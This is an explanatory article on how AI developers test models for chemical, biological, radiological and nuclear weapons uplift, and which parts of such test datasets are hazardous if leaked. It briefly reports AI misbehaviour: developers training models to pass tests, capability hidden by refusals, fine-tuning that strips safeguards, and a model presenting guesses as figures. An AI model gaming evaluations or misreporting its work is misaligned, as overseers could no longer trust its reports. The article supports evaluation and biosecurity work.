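# Building and safeguarding datasets that test whether AI models can help design weapons of mass destruction

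## What a weapons-capability test contains

Companies that build large AI models test them, usually before release, to find out whether they could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and independent evaluators such as SecureBio, which specializes in biology, also run tests. Coverage of the four classes is uneven. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a set of rules for severe risks, OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses them as a stand-in for chemical ones, because a biological weapon could do more harm. OpenAI still treats nuclear and radiological weapons as a research topic, partly because classified information complicates the work. Amazon tests its models for all four classes.

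To test whether a model can supply dangerous information, an evaluator has to ask for it, and somebody has to write down the correct answers for marking. The resulting file of questions and answers may be dangerous if it spreads.

### The vocabulary, with a school essay

A harmless case makes the terms easier. Suppose a school buys an AI tutor and instructs it never to write pupils' essays for them.

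A capability evaluation measures whether a model can help design a weapon. A refusal evaluation measures whether the model declines when a user asks for that help, and whether it still answers harmless questions on related topics. A model that always refuses may still be highly capable, so its refusals don't show that it lacks the ability.

OpenAI produced a real example in October 2026 with GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organizations. It has the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behavior) as OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra, but looser limits on what it will answer. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) gives both models' results on a test of hazardous biological knowledge. Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%, while Rosalind refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%, 15 points higher.

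Evaluators therefore have to decide how to mark a refusal. If a model refuses 20 of 100 questions, gets 60 right and gets 20 wrong, it scores 60% when refusals count as failures, 75% (60 out of 80) when they are dropped, and 80% when they count as correct. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) drops them, which estimates ability well only if the model would have done about as well on the questions it refused. Counting refusals as correct gives a ceiling, which OpenAI also calculates to allow for ability that safety training may hide. The choice mattered for Rosalind, because its adjusted score was 85.0% and the company's indicative line for "High" capability is 80%.

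Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability. The school would give the tutor the reading list and time to plan, try several ways of asking, and mark the best essay. Without that effort, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of GPT-3, which had been out for many months before researchers showed that it did much better when prompted to reason step by step. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still includes a 2024 admission that some of its own tests had lacked basic techniques, including step-by-step reasoning.

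How hard testers push a model to show what it can do depends on how skilled they assume the attacker is. For its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta tried a range of system prompts (standing instructions given to a model) and reported the best result in each area. It left out malicious fine-tuning (further training to strip away safeguards or add harmful skill) because it assumed the attacker is no expert in language models. That assumption is optimistic for a model whose weights anyone can download, and Meta says it intends to explore fine-tuning in later tests.

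Uplift is how much better a person does with the model than with other resources. A school could measure the uplift from an AI tutor by setting two groups of pupils the same essay, giving both the library and the web but only one the tutor, and comparing their marks. The result depends on what the group without the tutor can use. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. A trial whose control group searches today's internet has a stronger baseline, so it probably understates uplift as OpenAI defines it.

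An information hazard is a risk that arises because true information spreads, as when someone posts the answers to next week's exam. An attention hazard is a risk that arises from pointing people at a dangerous idea, even one that is already public. For example, if a head teacher tells pupils to keep away from the unlocked cabinet where the exam papers are, more pupils will try the handle, even though any of them could already have found the papers that way.

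### Four forms of test

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, divides biological safety tests into benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies. The benchmark category includes question sets and agent tasks, which differ enough to describe separately.

Question sets are cheap and repeatable, and can mostly be marked automatically. They also produce the most startling scores. An early variant of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a virology test for which SecureBio gives an expert baseline of 21.6%. A score like that shows that the model can answer hard questions correctly, but not whether a person could act on the answers.

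In an agent task, the model gets tools and a goal and works through many steps alone. In one such task, SecureBio has models rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of another, in which the model had to carry out several weeks of simulated laboratory work on three benign organisms, including recovering from its own mistakes. OpenAI does not yet have a threshold above which the result would count as concerning.

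In expert red-teaming, specialists talk with the model and pursue whatever looks worrying. This can turn up things that nobody thought to write a question about, but it is harder to repeat. In the exercise that Turner quotes, two experts in pandemic science used a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone with no special knowledge who is looking for ideas, and judged the model weak at coming up with them.

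An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) describes an Anthropic trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons. One group had the internet, and the other had Claude without its usual protections. Participants with the Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored higher and made fewer of the errors that the expert graders thought important. An earlier Anthropic experiment, on basic biology procedures in 2024, had found no evidence of improvement.

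A written plan leaves out the practical skill, materials and persistence that a real attempt would need. Laboratory trials come closer to a real attempt. Homeland Security News Wire lists an analysis by SecureBio and the research organization RAND that set out to explain why language models failed to improve novices' performance in a 2025 laboratory study. The transcripts showed that the models often gave wrong advice, though this finding may not apply to current models.

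*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial covered here, a study by an outside firm with nearly 800 participants. The study placed the model below Amazon's overall CBRN threshold but found meaningful uplift in planning a radiological attack, which purely biological tests would have missed. Amazon added filters and monitoring in response.

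### Why developers test

Most of these tests are meant to help decide which safeguards a model needs. The large developers have published safety frameworks that name levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level calls for. A test helps show which level a model has reached.

OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards against misuse before releasing the model. A model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to equipment, it can carry out the whole engineering cycle for a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI commits to halt further development in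 that case until it has specified adequate safeguards. This wording dates from April 2025, and Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) shows that OpenAI still applied it in October 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups the biological tests by whether they relate to High or to Critical. OpenAI rated the model High, according to the passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

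Anthropic draws similar lines in different terms. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, 2026, sets one threshold for weapons that already exist in some form and another for novel weapons. A model crosses the first threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. Anthropic responds with protections called ASL-3, which include automatic filters on the model's inputs and outputs. A model crosses the second threshold, which Anthropic revised in May 2026, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. The second threshold covers novel weapons that could do harm on the scale of COVID-19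 or worse.

Both companies define their thresholds by what people could do with a model, but most tests yield a percentage, so deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgment. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will settle that question. When it first activated ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4, it said it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. Under that standard, a weak or ambiguous test favors adding safeguards, which gives developers a reason to want rigorous tests.

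The law has started to matter as well. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to show how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act.

### The parts of the dataset

Whatever its form, a test leaves behind much the same set of materials.

| Part | What it is for | At the school |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Describes who might do harm, by what steps, and where a model could help, so that evaluators know what to ask | Pupils short of time will hand in the tutor's work as their own |
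| Questions or tasks | Set the model to work on one of those steps | The essay titles |
| Answer key | Lets a person or a program mark the output | The marking scheme and sample essays |
| Elicitation material | Brings out full ability, through prompts, tools or extra training data | The reading list and the request that worked best |
| Model outputs | Supply what the graders mark, and let others check the marking | The tutor's essays |
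| Scores | Inform the decision about safeguards | The marks |

A test's questions, answer key and scores are often stored together, but leaking some of them could do far more harm than leaking others. A question reveals which step an expert considered difficult enough to ask about. The answer key provides the solution, and because specialists have usually checked it, it may be more reliable than anything an amateur would find by searching. A model's overall score reveals no chemistry, but its scores on individual questions show where its advice is reliable.

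Outputs are the hardest part to judge in advance, because a strong model with its safeguards off may write something correct and harmful that appears nowhere in the test. OpenAI held its exercise with the two pandemic experts in a secure environment and shared no details outside the testing group. It published the overall verdict but withheld specific findings, reasoning that publishing them could draw attention to harmful ideas (an attention hazard).

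Threat models vary greatly in how much they reveal. The Frontier Model Forum publishes a general list of stages, from having the idea to releasing the agent and beyond, and a reader learns little from it beyond common sense. A threat model that ranked the real obstacles for a real group would reveal much more. Whole tests vary too. Meta sorts its chemical and biological tests into public tests, private tests of dual-use skills (those that serve both medicine and weapons), and private tests of work that maps directly onto harmful agents or deliberate stand-ins for them.

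### An early statement of the problem

The 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues was an early description of the difficulty. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. They mainly argued for more testing of dangerous capabilities, but near the end they listed ways the testing could itself do harm.

The first item on the list is the spread of the capabilities under test through four kinds of material, one of which is evaluation datasets. The paper describes these datasets in one sentence as dual use, because other people could fine-tune models on them. Fine-tuning typically uses examples of a request paired with a good response, and a set of questions with its answer key already has that format. The qualities that make a test informative, such as difficulty and careful checking by experts, would also make it better training material.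 The paper based its dual-use claim on reasoning, not an experiment, so how much a model would gain from a few hundred questions remained open.

Elicitation techniques are another kind of sensitive information, since a method that draws a dangerous ability out of one model may work on similar ones. The paper urges the most caution for methods that took creativity, expert knowledge or long trial and error to find. It also urges caution about models that researchers train to be dangerous in order to study them, and compares the more inventive work of this kind to "gain-of-function" research in virology. It lists even bare results as sensitive, repeating a remark about the 1940s that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb was that it was possible.

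The other hazards the paper describes have less to do with weapons knowledge. A developer that sees a rival's results may rush its own release. Running a test can hurt people, for instance by distressing crowdworkers the model contacts. A widely circulated test can also stop working, either because its questions accidentally end up in training data or because a developer trains its model to pass. The paper compares the second case to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. As a remedy, it suggests keeping some tests private.

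Evaluators may keep a dataset private for two separate reasons, which are easy to confuse. They may fear what others would learn from it, or they may only want to test the next model on questions it has not seen. The second reason applies even to harmless questions, just as a school keeps next year's essay titles secret.

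## How the data could cause harm if it spread

A leaked dataset does harm only if it brings someone closer to a weapon than they would otherwise get, so the danger depends on who reads it as well as what it contains. A question that would give a trained virologist an idea might be useless to a student who has never worked in a laboratory, and a government weapons program might already know the answer. Evaluators can sometimes detect a leak, but they can't retrieve the copies.

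### Answers that instruct a reader

The most direct danger is that someone follows the answer key. The answer would have to be correct and cover a step the reader was stuck on, and the reader would need the materials and skill to act on it. The people with the most to gain are probably those who have some training and equipment but keep failing at particular steps, though that is a judgment. Researchers can't hand out a hazardous answer key to see what people do with it, so the nearest evidence comes from a trial in which beginners could ask AI models for help with laboratory work on a safe stand-in.

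*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which the research group Active Site ran in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks they attempted five tasks that model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with safety classifiers switched off. All participants received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using language models, but nobody taught them the tasks.

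The main measure was whether a participant finished all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models had a higher success rate at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. That group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that access to models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, a slight hindrance, to 2.62.

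Sceptics say results like these support the long-standing argument that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how gained from practice and from watching others. On that view, a leaked answer key would only give beginners more text, when what they lacked was practical skill. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models' written answers were already strong. In reflections published by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's authors notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

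The transcripts complicate that argument. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports the SecureBio and RAND analysis of one core task. The task began with desk work, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable way to join them. Of the 77 participants with access to models, 60 requested materials. The original study counted 56 of those requests as correct, but only 12 people finished the task, so the difficulty seemed to be in the lab work.

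However, many of the 56 had asked for extra pieces along with the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks to see what people used in their last attempt. They found that 27 had combined the wrong pieces and another four had used the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

This is indirect evidence that a checked answer key would be useful, since the models had often given participants wrong advice. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful at the bench than the others.

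The trial also does not settle how far practical obstacles protect the public. A real attempt would be harder, because the organizers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, and they set the tasks separately, so participants never had to carry a project through from start to finish. But the trial was too small to rule out a useful effect from the models. Its planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to finish the core tasks. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

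### What the trial leaves open about newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and cope better with badly written prompts. They expect that a repeat of the trial could find more uplift. Computer-based tests also suggest that uplift could be greater. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, every model beat the median human expert on all three tasks, including writing instructions for a laboratory robot. People also seem to benefit from using models. In a study by Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, with SecureBio and university researchers, non-experts with AI help did better than trained experts on several biosecurity benchmarks.

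None of these results shows a beginner doing better at the bench with a 2026 model. With correct advice, many more people might complete the work, or they might just get sooner to a practical step they can't manage. The Active Site trial also does not settle how much a model helps people with some training, who may matter more than complete beginners.

Even a large laboratory effect might not carry over fully to the outside world. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a trial that hasn't yet taken place found a fivefold uplift. They evidently expected other obstacles to limit the effect of the uplift, but a doubling would still be worrying.

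Better models also change how useful a leaked answer key would be. The key adds little for someone who can get the same answers from a chatbot. But developers put filters on their strongest models to block this kind of request, so a leaked key would be most useful to people who can't get the answers from those models.

### Public facts, collected and checked

The most common objection to these concerns is that the information is already public. Textbooks and journals do contain much of the biology and chemistry in these tests, and restricting access to a question protects very little if a single search would turn up the answer.

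The Active Site trial gives the objection some support. Participants in the internet group could use search engines, scientific databases, online textbooks and videos, and could read discussion forums without posting. More than half learned to grow cells, a task the organizers had expected to be hard because biologists usually learn it from a mentor. So public material can teach more practical skill than experts assume, which weakens the case for secrecy. It also makes the need for a teacher a less reliable safeguard.

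The objection is weaker when the hard part is sorting the facts. In the desk task, participants had every sequence they needed and would have found the answer by reading closely, yet more than half of those who requested materials ended up with an unworkable plan. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognize a wrong answer or to know what to ask next. A specialist who checks an answer key sorts right answers from wrong ones for them.

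Collecting public facts adds to the hazard when reliable sources are mixed with unreliable ones, when telling them apart takes expertise, or when the facts are useful only in combination. The collection mainly helps someone who can follow good instructions but can't identify them, while it saves an expert a few days of reading.

The layout of a test also affects the risk. A reader would struggle to turn a benchmark of several hundred unrelated questions into a plan. A long agent task that follows one piece of work from beginning to end is much closer to a manual, even if each fact in it came from a library. It would make sense to treat such tasks as more hazardous than their separate facts suggest, though this too is a judgment.

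### Data used to train another model

Someone could also train a model on a leaked dataset, which is the reason Shevlane and colleagues gave for calling evaluation datasets dual use. Whoever did this would need a model whose weights they could change, some computing power and some skill in machine learning, but no knowledge of biology. Once they had shared the retrained model, people with neither kind of expertise could use it. The training would only add to the danger if the data taught the model something new.

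In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how easily a model can acquire knowledge that its makers left out. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained some on a full collection of web text and others on a version without documents that a filter had linked to dual-use biology. The strictest filter removed about one document in twelve. The filtered models did much worse on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions used as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge, and scored no better than chance in one version of the test. They showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

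O'Brien and colleagues then simulated an attack by trying to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models withstood training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of specialist text, more than ten times as much as the other safeguards in the comparison could withstand. The text used in this attack came from a collection that other researchers had built to help models unlearn dangerous material.

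A typical question set, with 500 questions and answers of a paragraph or two, might come to 150,000 tokens, about 1/2,000 of the text that failed to restore the missing knowledge. A model seems unlikely to learn a new subject from a leak of that size.

Many models, however, have the knowledge and have only been trained to withhold it. Their safeguards can be fragile. O'Brien and colleagues found that one kind failed even when the model was trained on ordinary encyclopedia text, so an attacker wouldn't need a hazardous dataset to defeat it. The leaked questions might matter more if a model knows the facts but applies them badly, and learns to do better from a few hundred expert solutions. The study didn't test this case. Current models are also much larger than the ones in the study and may learn more from fewer examples.

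A leaked file could be useful even to someone who doesn't train a model on it. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. They point out that a person who can search for such a passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. The model might still explain the passage to someone who couldn't follow it.

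The evidence is more worrying for models that learn from biological data instead of prose. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) covers results from two such models. The developers of ESM3, which designs proteins, left viral proteins out of its training data, and the model did noticeably worse on virus benchmarks. The developers of Evo 2, which works with genomes, left out a broad class of viruses, and the model did poorly on related predictions about viruses that infect humans. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors later trained Evo 2 on some of the missing data, and its predictions improved, including on viral sequences they had held out of that training.

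Even with better predictions, making a working pathogen would still take much more work. Bloomfield and colleagues sort pathogen data into five levels, with stricter access at each, but they call the evidence early and describe the classification as hypotheses. It is based on the assumption that training on data mainly improves a model's abilities in closely related subjects. They acknowledge that some models already predict how well a virus will do from genetic sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that they rank as most sensitive. If models can generalize that well, the levels will need revision.

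Most question sets contain no such data, so these results have little bearing on them. They matter more for agent tasks that come with biological data files, and most for tests that include newly commissioned laboratory measurements. Bloomfield and colleagues concentrate on newly created data because it is expensive and takes expertise to produce, whereas computing and code are widely available. An attacker who can't afford to run the experiments might find the results in a test that includes them.

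### Questions that point to promising ideas

A question can give a reader a harmful idea even without its answer. Most beginners would get nowhere with only a hint, but someone with the right skills and tools who has never thought about misusing them could get much further. The question might help that person more than an answer key full of things they already know.

Direct evidence is scarce, but one well-known case began in much this way. A Swiss conference series on arms control invites scientists to talk about new technology. According to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, the invitation often prompts speakers to think about how others could misuse their work. In 2021, one speaker described how a team at his company had tested whether the software they had developed to find medicines could be misused. The company already had the software and the skill,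 so the team only had to decide to look.

Withholding the answer key may not keep the answers secret. On WMDP-Bio, which gives four options per question, O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gives 46% accuracy, against 25% for guessing at random. Question writers tend to put more care and detail into the correct option. WMDP-Bio is public and harmless, but a restricted test with the same flaw would reveal many of its answers to anyone who noticed the pattern. Open-ended questions avoid this problem, though a very specific one can still imply most of its answer.

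### Model outputs more dangerous than the questions

The company in that case was Collaborations Pharmaceuticals. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) describes the exercise. In under six hours, the software produced tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, including known chemical warfare agents and new structures that it predicted would be more toxic. The team used publicly available data, made none of the molecules, and withheld the operational details from the paper.

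A reviewer who saw only the one-sentence request behind the exercise would have found no technical secret in it. All the sensitive material was in the output, which didn't exist until somebody ran the software. A capability evaluation can also produce sensitive material from a prompt that contains none when testers give a strong model an open-ended task. Urbina and colleagues used a specialized molecule generator, so the case doesn't show how often a general chatbot would do this.

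Such an output can cause harm only if it is correct and someone can tell that it is. Nobody has tested the toxicity of the new structures. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug research, notes that the exercise showed how easily researchers could redirect a drug-design tool, but not whether the individual molecules work as predicted. An attacker with a list of tens of thousands of untested candidates would still have a great deal to do.

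Margaret Kosal, who studies technology and security, writes in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* that making the chemicals requires advanced chemistry and engineering, suitable materials, and safe handling of the product. This is difficult for known chemicals, and she expects it to be harder for new ones whose properties nobody has studied. The list would therefore be most useful to a large, well-equipped organization.

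That complicates another sceptical argument, that state weapons programs don't need leaked tests. The argument is convincing for established methods, because a state with its own specialists can write a better answer key than it could steal. It is less convincing for new designs. Kosal allows that AI tools may lower barriers for an extremely motivated actor, and gives a sophisticated state program as the example.

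The team publicized the result but withheld what others would need to repeat it. They presented it at the Swiss conference and later briefed the White House science office, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Filippa Lentzos, a co-author, hoped the work would help policymakers. The publicity showed both policymakers and potential attackers that drug discovery AI could be repurposed in this way, and nobody knows how many of either group acted on it.

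### The parts ranked by likely hazard

The table ranks the parts of a dataset from most to least hazardous. The ranking applies to a test with real technical content, and every part would be less hazardous if the test used a harmless substitute. None of the studies above compares the parts, so the whole order is a judgment. The last column shows how much evidence supports each part's place.

| Part | Who would gain most | Support for its place |
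|---|---|---|
| Outputs of a strong model on open-ended tasks, with safeguards off | Experts with a well-equipped laboratory | One published case, with a specialized model and untested molecules |
| Answer key for difficult practical steps | People with some training who are stuck | Indirect evidence from the Active Site transcripts |
| Elicitation material, including extra training data | People who can retrain a model, and anyone they share it with | Experiments on biological data and large text collections; judgment for small question sets |
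| Detailed threat model that ranks the real obstacles | Planners deciding where to put their effort | Judgment |
| Questions without answers | Skilled people who lacked the idea | Mostly judgment; one public test shows that answer options can give away the key |
| Scores | People choosing which model to ask, and on which topics | Judgment |

Model outputs rank first because nobody can review them before the test runs and because they may contain new information. On a routine test of textbook knowledge, they would rank below the answer key, since they would contain the same facts with more mistakes.

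The order also holds only if each part leaks alone. If graded outputs leak with their marks, a reader can tell which ones the experts judged correct and use those as a second answer key.

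## Deciding whether a test needs sensitive material

Nobody can take back a leaked answer key, so an evaluator should ask whether a test needs one before anybody writes it. If the developer would do the same thing whatever the score, sensitive questions create a hazard without informing any decision. If a less sensitive test would inform the decision as well, the evaluator should use it instead.

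The evaluator has to name the decision that the test will inform, because a test that is useless for one decision can be valuable for another. For example, a developer that has already decided to put filters on a model may still need to know whether it can safely publish the weights.

Anthropic already applies this reasoning to expensive tests. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it explains that it may skip laborious work such as uplift trials for models that don't push the frontier, because the results probably wouldn't change its assessment. It may also spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the protections for that threshold are already in place. The same reasoning applies more strongly to sensitive questions, because they can leak as well as cost money.

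### Why a high score is hard to interpret

A low score on an easy test is reassuring because it shows that the model lacks something a harder task requires, but a high score shows only that the model has that one thing. Similarly, pupils need arithmetic to pass calculus, but many who are good at arithmetic would still fail calculus.

In 2025, the research group Epoch AI reviewed what eight AI companies had published about their biological tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. The review treats a poor result on the public benchmarks as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but calls a good result "highly ambiguous". By then, models scored clearly above the human expert level on most of the public multiple-choice tests, up from below it in early 2023. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google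 DeepMind's. Epoch AI found no published biological results from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

Sceptics who stress tacit knowledge could accept all those high scores, since a written test does not measure manual skill or access to a laboratory. Epoch AI thought this objection was partly right but overstated, because expert virologists did not seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles and many people already have access to laboratories. The reviewers concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, and no good grounds for ruling it out.

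Low scores can also mislead, because a model may refuse questions it could answer. Anthropic found that refusals lowered results in its red-teaming, uplift trials and automated tests for known weapons, so it took several of the Mythos 5.1 scores from an earlier version without the usual safety training. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed.

An easy test becomes less useful as models improve. Once nearly every model passes, including harmless ones, passing is almost no evidence of danger, and the evaluator needs harder questions. The obvious way to write them is to move from textbook facts to practical details that specialists know and search engines don't find. Epoch AI rated a virology troubleshooting test well above textbook-style tests because it asks about such details. The answers to these questions are also more dangerous if they leak, so the need for harder questions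 pushes evaluators towards more hazardous material.

### An example with invented numbers

In an example with invented figures, evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model would give an attacker serious uplift. They have a public test on which 95% of dangerous models would score high, but so would 60% of the others. They could also write a sensitive test on which 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of the others would score high. Among 1,000 such models, they would expect 200 to be dangerous.

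| Group | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Chance that a model in the group is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Low on the public test | 10 | 320 | 3% |
| High on the public test | 190 | 480 | 28% |
| High on the public test, then high on the sensitive test | 171 | 48 | 78% |
| High on the public test, then low on the sensitive test | 19 | 432 | 4% |

A low score on the public test cuts the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to 3%, which might be low enough to skip the sensitive test. A high score raises the chance only to 28%, because most models that score high are harmless. The sensitive test is far more informative at that point, since its result would change that 28% to either 78% or 4%.

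If the public test became saturated, so that 95% of the harmless models also scored high, a high score would leave the chance at 20%, and the evaluators would learn nothing from it.

The last two rows assume that the tests make their mistakes independently, so a harmless model that scored high on the public test is no more likely than any other harmless model to score high on the sensitive one. This probably overstates how much the sensitive test adds. If both are written exams in virology, a model that is good at written exams but no use in a laboratory could do well on both. Suppose the sensitive test gave a high score to 30% of the harmless models that had passed the public test, instead of 10%. The chance that a model with two high scores is dangerous would then be 54%, not 78%. A sensitive test is worth more if it is a different kind of test from the public one, and a harder set of similar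 questions may add less than its difficulty suggests.

### When the sensitive test is worth nothing

Whether the evaluators should write the sensitive test depends on what the developer would do at 28%, 78% and 4%. If it would add strong safeguards at 28% and drop them at 4%, the test could change its decision. If it would keep them at 4% as well, even an accurate test would not change this decision, and the evaluators would have created a hazardous file for no purpose.

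Assigning a loss to each outcome shows when each case applies. Suppose that strong safeguards work perfectly but cause a loss of 1 unit per model, mostly because they prevent some legitimate use, and that releasing a dangerous model without them causes a loss of 10. Putting safeguards on all 670 models that scored high on the public test would cause a loss of 670. If the developer instead ran the sensitive test and put safeguards only on the 219 models that scored high again, the loss would be 219 from the safeguards plus 190 from the 19 dangerous models the test missed. The total is 409, a reduction of about 0.39 for each of the 670 models. That is the most the test could be worth, and it has to outweigh the work of writing the test and the risk of a leak.

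The net saving shrinks as the harm from a missed model grows. If each miss does 24 units of harm instead of 10, the 19 misses do 456, slightly more than the 451 units the developer saves by leaving safeguards off the models that scored low. At that level of harm or above, the developer does better to put safeguards on every model that passes the public test, and it doesn't need the sensitive test.

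The calculation should use the harm of a pandemic multiplied by the chance that somebody would use an unprotected model to attempt an attack and succeed. Nobody knows that chance well, so the decision isn't settled by the fact that a pandemic would do vastly more than 24 times as much harm as blocking some biology questions. The example also covers only one decision. A developer that is keeping its safeguards on might still want the sensitive test to find out which topics its filters should cover.

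### Safeguards without proof

Anthropic faced a choice like this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. The tests in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) included uplift trials, expert red-teaming and several sets of virology tasks. Epoch AI counted ten biological evaluations, more than any other company had reported. The results did not settle whether the model had crossed the company's first threshold, but Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections anyway, calling the step "precautionary and provisional".

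Epoch AI judged the decision largely justified because the danger remained plausible after the existing tests, and reducing the uncertainty might take harder ones. It suggested laboratory trials, perhaps every six months, but doubted that even those would fully settle the question, partly because a trial may end long before a determined attacker would give up.

OpenAI made a similar choice later that year. Its *ChatGPT agent*, which covers a product that can browse the web and run code, describes treating the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it belonged in that category.

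In both cases the developer asked whether the tests had shown the model to be safe, rather than dangerous. Once models do well on the easy tests, a developer following this precautionary rule will apply safeguards unless it has much stronger evidence of safety. Epoch AI pointed out that companies can avoid costly precautions by testing too little or reporting too low a result. The rule weakens this incentive because testing too little no longer lets a company avoid the precautions.

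### The judgement on Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic has two thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for new ones. By September 2026, its harder decision had moved up from CB-1 to CB-2. Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is only for vetted users.

For CB-1, the company wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether the model qualified, and it applied the same protections as it had for earlier models. Further testing at this level is therefore of little use in deciding whether to apply them. A commentary on the same document, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, says there is no longer much point in checking.

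Anthropic still ran three automated tests at this level, but it plans to retire one of them, a DNA-design task. The automatic marking may reject designs that would work and accept ones that wouldn't, and the company doubts that a good score means the designs are biologically viable. Such doubts are a reason to drop a sensitive test even when the decision is still open. The sensitive test in the invented example was useful only because it rarely gave a harmless model a high score.

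Anthropic had not assumed an answer to the CB-2 question, whether Mythos 5.1 could stand in for a world-leading specialist, and it began with two automated tasks that use harmless biology. In one, the model studied measurements of RNA sequences without being told what they measured, then predicted the scores of other sequences and designed new ones. Dyno Therapeutics, the company behind the task, had given it to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Mythos 5.1 beat the 75th percentile of that group on design and the 90th on prediction. It also passed the mark set for the other task, which involved a virus that causes no disease and is used in gene therapy research.

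Anthropic still concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. It describes both tasks as early indicators that are "necessary but insufficient". Failing them would have been strong evidence against CB-2, but a high score did not settle whether the model had reached it, even though the tasks are much harder than a textbook quiz.

The conclusion rested mainly on people's experience of working with the model. Biology experts gave it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. Testers said the model rarely produced new ideas, made overoptimistic plans and sometimes presented guesses as figures. It corrected itself readily when challenged, but users who didn't know enough to challenge it tended to carry its mistakes forward.

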